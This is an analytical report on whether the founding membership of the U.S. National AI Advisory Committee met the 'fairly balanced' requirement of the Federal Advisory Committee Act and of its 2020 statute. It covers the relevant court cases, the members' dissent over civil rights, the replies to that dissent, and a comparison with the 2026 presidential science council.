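FACA's balance rule covers "the functions to be performed" as well as points of view, so whether a committee is balanced depends partly on its job. A panel of bankers might be acceptable for a narrow question about accounting, but not for one about who should get a mortgage. The General Services Administration, which writes the detailed rules for advisory committees, tells agencies to consider a committee's mission, the effects of its advice and the need for "divergent points of view".

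### Why courts rarely enforce the rule

An important early case concerned a food safety committee at the Department of Agriculture. It had 18 members, including six from food companies and six from federal agencies, according to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, a case summary. Consumer groups sued because none of the 18 represented consumers. In 1989 the three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington each wrote a separate opinion:

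- Judge Silberman would have dismissed the case, because he saw no principled way for a court to decide which viewpoints deserved a seat.
- Judge Friedman was willing to judge the balance and found it acceptable. He thought the work was so technical that the committee did not need a consumer advocate, and that the choice of members lay largely with the official who appointed them.
- Judge Edwards dissented. He thought the committee would be recommending rules that affected the public's health, so it needed someone to represent consumers.

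The consumer groups therefore lost, even though two of the three judges thought that courts could enforce the rule.

Edwards's dissent in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* offers a fairly practical test. He argued that Congress meant courts to look at members' jobs and backgrounds, not to question them about their opinions. On this view, a court can presume that people from industry will tend to represent industry's interests. He also gave an example of how a committee's task matters. The appeals court had accepted a commission of only business leaders when its job was to find savings in government, but a lower court found the same commission unbalanced in 1983, after it went beyond that job into policy on federal food benefits.

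Later judges found the 1989 decision hard to apply. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the case law a "legal quagmire". In the western states, Judge Smith held in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008) that courts could not review the balance of certain trade committees because the statutes gave courts "no meaningful standards to apply". Appeals courts in three other regions have held that the balance rule is enforceable.

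The plaintiff in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had a much easier case. Attorney General William Barr had appointed 18 people to a presidential commission on policing. All were current or former law enforcement officials, and none had a background in civil rights, criminal defence or community work. Judge John Bates ruled that the words "fairly balanced" give courts guidance "at least in extreme cases". He ordered the commission to stop work and release nothing until it complied with FACA. But the following month he allowed the government to release the commission's report, according to JURIST's *Federal judge approves release of controversial Trump administration police reform report* (2020).

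*The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the balance rule as "generally unused" because courts either decline to review it or defer heavily to officials. It proposes that courts stop counting seats and instead check whether a committee's records include all the relevant viewpoints.

Enforcement of FACA may be getting stricter. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointments to the government's vaccine advisory committee because they likely violated the act, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). Kennedy had dismissed nearly all the previous members, and his replacements included some vocal vaccine sceptics, according to the Georgetown Center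 for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to Childhood* (2026). The government appealed, and in June its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn, complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

Nobody appears to have sued over NAIAC's membership. EPIC, which sued the earlier AI commission over secrecy, lists no case against this committee, and CAIDP's page of complaints about the committee mentions no lawsuit.

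A lawsuit over NAIAC's balance would probably have failed, because its mix of sectors was far less one-sided than that of Barr's commission. A plaintiff's best argument would have rested on the committee's task, which was mostly about policy. Friedman's reasoning about technical work would therefore have protected NAIAC less well than it protected the food committee.

### The roster compared with the Act

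Critics can also cite the 2020 Act, which is more specific than FACA about membership. The next table compares the membership categories in the U.S. Code with the affiliations that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced.

| Category in the Act | Founding members who fit it |
|---|---|
| Academic institutions | Seven |
| Companies "across diverse sectors" | Twelve, all from technology companies |
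| Nonprofit and civil society entities | Seven |
| Civil rights organisations | None whose main work is civil rights |
| Disability rights organisations | None |
| Federal laboratories | None |
| Geographic diversity | Academics from five states; Commerce did not list members' home states |

None of the 12 company members came from a bank, a hospital, a carmaker or a farm business. A count of industry seats does not separate companies that buy AI from those that sell it, though the two often want different things. For instance, a hospital using a faulty diagnostic tool would probably want the developer to be liable for the harm.

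Some nonprofit members, such as Vogel, Haven and Gonzales, worked on subjects close to civil rights, but none of them led an organisation like the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which brings civil rights cases. The main committee had no member comparable to the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who later joined the law enforcement subcommittee.

Whether these gaps broke the Act depends on how one reads its list. On the stricter reading, every category needed a member, because the committee "shall consist of" people with perspectives "including from" the places listed. Congress also named civil rights and disability rights organisations separately, although "nonprofit and civil society entities" already covered them, and this would have served little purpose if the Secretary could leave them out.

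On the looser reading, the Act requires only "broad and interdisciplinary expertise and perspectives", and the list gives examples of where to find them, since "including" normally introduces examples. Congress also set no quotas for the committee, though it did for the research task force. Members might also bring perspectives from former jobs. Two had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and arguably brought the perspective of federal laboratories.

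The looser reading is probably better in law. But the stricter reading seems closer to what Congress hoped for, and with 27 seats to fill, Commerce could easily have followed it. The ban on full-time federal employees explains part of the gap in laboratory representation, but not the lack of a civil rights or disability rights organisation.

### Objections in 2022

The clearest objection to the membership at the time came from Sylvia Trujillo, senior director of policy at OCHIN, a health network. In a comment of 25 April 2022, which NIST published, she noted that health care providers were already using AI and wrote that there were "no representative/clinicians" with experience of delivering care in underserved communities. She did not add "on the committee", but she appears to have meant it, because she then asked how the committee would take account of the needs of particular sectors.

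Trujillo was right about the roster, since no member was affiliated with a health care provider. She urged the committee to set up a working group of people from health care, especially those who treat patients in the poorest communities. None of the five groups Vogel announced nine days later was about health.

Joseph Keller of the American Psychological Association raised a milder concern, asking how the committee valued the social, behavioural and psychological sciences alongside computing and engineering. Frederick Oswald, a workplace psychologist, was a member, which partly answered his question.

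None of the 42 people who wrote in before the first meeting objected to the number of seats industry held. Direct criticism of industry's share is hard to find elsewhere in 2022. Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* (2022) reproduced the list of names and quoted an official praising the "diverse leaders" on it. CAIDP was the committee's most persistent critic that year, but its complaints were about openness, the report's contractor and the missing subcommittee. Its web page describes some members as coming from federal laboratories, but none of the founding members did.

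This silence is weak evidence of approval, because few people outside the field were following AI policy closely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the committee had not yet given any advice to criticise.

### The four members' statement

The most substantial criticism came a year later, from inside the committee. In *Member Perspective*, a statement dated 24 April 2023, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) argued that the committee should have anchored its work in civil and human rights. The other two signatories were Frank Pasquale, a law professor, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO. The four wrote it for the section of the Year One report set aside for members' individual views.

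The four welcomed many of the report's recommendations. Their complaint was that the committee needed a strategy built on lasting values as well as answers to immediate problems. They had pressed for a framework like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022. The draft report referred to the Blueprint, but they called this "insufficient". In their view, American policy should put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They asked for several things:

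- laws from Congress, starting with comprehensive protection for personal data
- audits in the public interest, and impact assessments with ways to remedy harm
- protection for workers, especially low-paid ones, whom employers hire, fire and monitor with algorithms
- an immediate start for the law enforcement subcommittee
- much more public debate, in which people could see how the members' views differed

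Their statement is evidence of a disagreement over priorities and only indirect evidence about the balance of members, because they did not complain about how many seats companies had.

The final report supports much of what the critics wrote. Only one of its 24 recommended actions, more resources for civil rights enforcement, has civil rights in its title. Of the six actions on the workforce, one would improve labour market data, and the other five concern the government's own staff or immigration. None would protect workers from management by algorithm. The report's first recommended action is to support the use of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

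The Blueprint had some influence. In the introduction, NAIAC lists "core beliefs" that closely resemble the Blueprint's principles, including safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, and a right to know when a machine is making a decision. These ideas are much less prominent in the recommended actions.

The signatures don't divide neatly by sector, which weakens the case for blaming this on the number of company seats. O'Sullivan, who signed, ran a company. Six of the seven academics and four of the six remaining nonprofit members did not sign, though some may have sympathised. Academics and nonprofit members held half of the 26 seats by then, so they could have been a powerful bloc if they had agreed on a rights framework.

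The committee's procedure may have mattered more than its balance of members. NAIAC presented the report as the consensus of all its members, which would have favoured proposals that nobody strongly opposed. The four who disagreed could publish their disagreement but not make their framework the basis of the report.

They had more success later. In June 2023 the committee held briefings with invited leaders from disability, labour and human rights groups, according to NAIAC's *Exploring the Impact of AI* (2023). These groups could give their views but had no vote. NIST's *NAIAC Document Archive* (2025) also lists an October 2023 recommendation on applying NIST's framework with a "Rights-Respecting Approach". Its title suggests that the committee kept NIST's framework as the base and added rights to it, whereas the four had wanted to start from rights. The subcommittee's members had been chosen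 by the time of the statement, so its launch is weak evidence of the four's influence.

### The replies

Vogel defended the membership at the first meeting, before much criticism had appeared. "Each of us comes with different experiences, expertise, and ideas," she said, according to MeriTalk. "And that is on purpose." She credited Commerce's leaders with seeking a "broad cross-section" of places, perspectives and backgrounds, so that the committee could model how people from different sectors should develop AI together.

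The roster partly supports Vogel. The committee included a trade unionist, a robotics engineer, a chipmaker's executive and a critic of data-driven technology, so its members did have a wide range of views. But a varied committee can still have specific gaps, and Vogel did not address the missing categories in her remarks. She was also describing the intentions of the officials who had appointed her.

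Members gave fuller accounts in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), a public discussion held at the Washington research institute on 26 April, two days after the date of the four members' statement. The speakers were Vogel, Gonzales, Townsend of SAS and Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. None of the four dissenters was on the panel. The moderator disclosed that Amazon helped to fund Brookings' governance programme, and said that the institute was independent.

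One reply was that the committee needed people who knew the technology. Vogel said the research working group had both an academic and an industry lead because so much AI development was happening in companies. She said an academic lead alone would have been "more aspirational than a reflection of reality". Sivasubramanian said progress would increasingly depend on talent, computing power and data. The four dissenters had pointed to the same concentration of resources in AI companies, but saw it as a reason for stronger public rules.

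This is a good argument for having some company members, particularly on research, but a weaker one for industry's share of the whole committee. Half of the company members had jobs centred on responsible AI, and several academics could supply technical knowledge. Edwards had also rejected the idea that needing technical expertise removes the need for balance.

Another reply was that members did not speak for their employers. Vogel told the audience that members had been "appointed each in our individual capacity", which matches their status as special government employees. Gonzales, who had worked at Facebook, criticised company leaders who professed a commitment to responsible AI a week after they had "decimated their ethical AI departments". Her criticism showed that a background in industry does not determine a person's views. Under Edwards's test, however, this reply would carry little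 weight, because a court would look at members' jobs and backgrounds.

Gonzales also said she wanted the committee to include "voices that typically are not included", and that it was doing so under Vogel's leadership. She looked forward to engaging more outside groups in the second year. The June briefings followed two months later.

Vogel's answers to the audience help explain why the report was cautious. When a student asked how the government would enforce any rules, she mentioned better funding and leadership for the agencies responsible, then added, "that's as much as we aligned on for the first year". Asked about changing the law that shields internet platforms from liability, she replied that the committee advised the White House and had not considered legislation part of its mandate. On that reading, the dissenters' call for a privacy law was outside the mandate. The committee did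 not apply this reading consistently, since several of the report's actions asked for funding that only Congress could provide.

### The science council of 2026

NAIAC's membership looks quite mixed compared with that of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Of the first 13 members President Trump named to that council in March 2026, 12 came from business, and the other was John Martinis, a university physicist. Industry held only about half of NAIAC's seats.

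The council's new members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Larry Ellison of Oracle. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) described the group as leaning heavily towards industry leaders and investors. By contrast, *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) pointed out that eight of the 15 people who served on the council during Trump's first term were university scientists.

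The comparison is limited because the council covers all of science and technology. It can also have up to 24 members, and the White House has promised more appointments soon. NAIAC's founding members had to meet the standard in their own statute, whether or not they were more balanced than a later panel.
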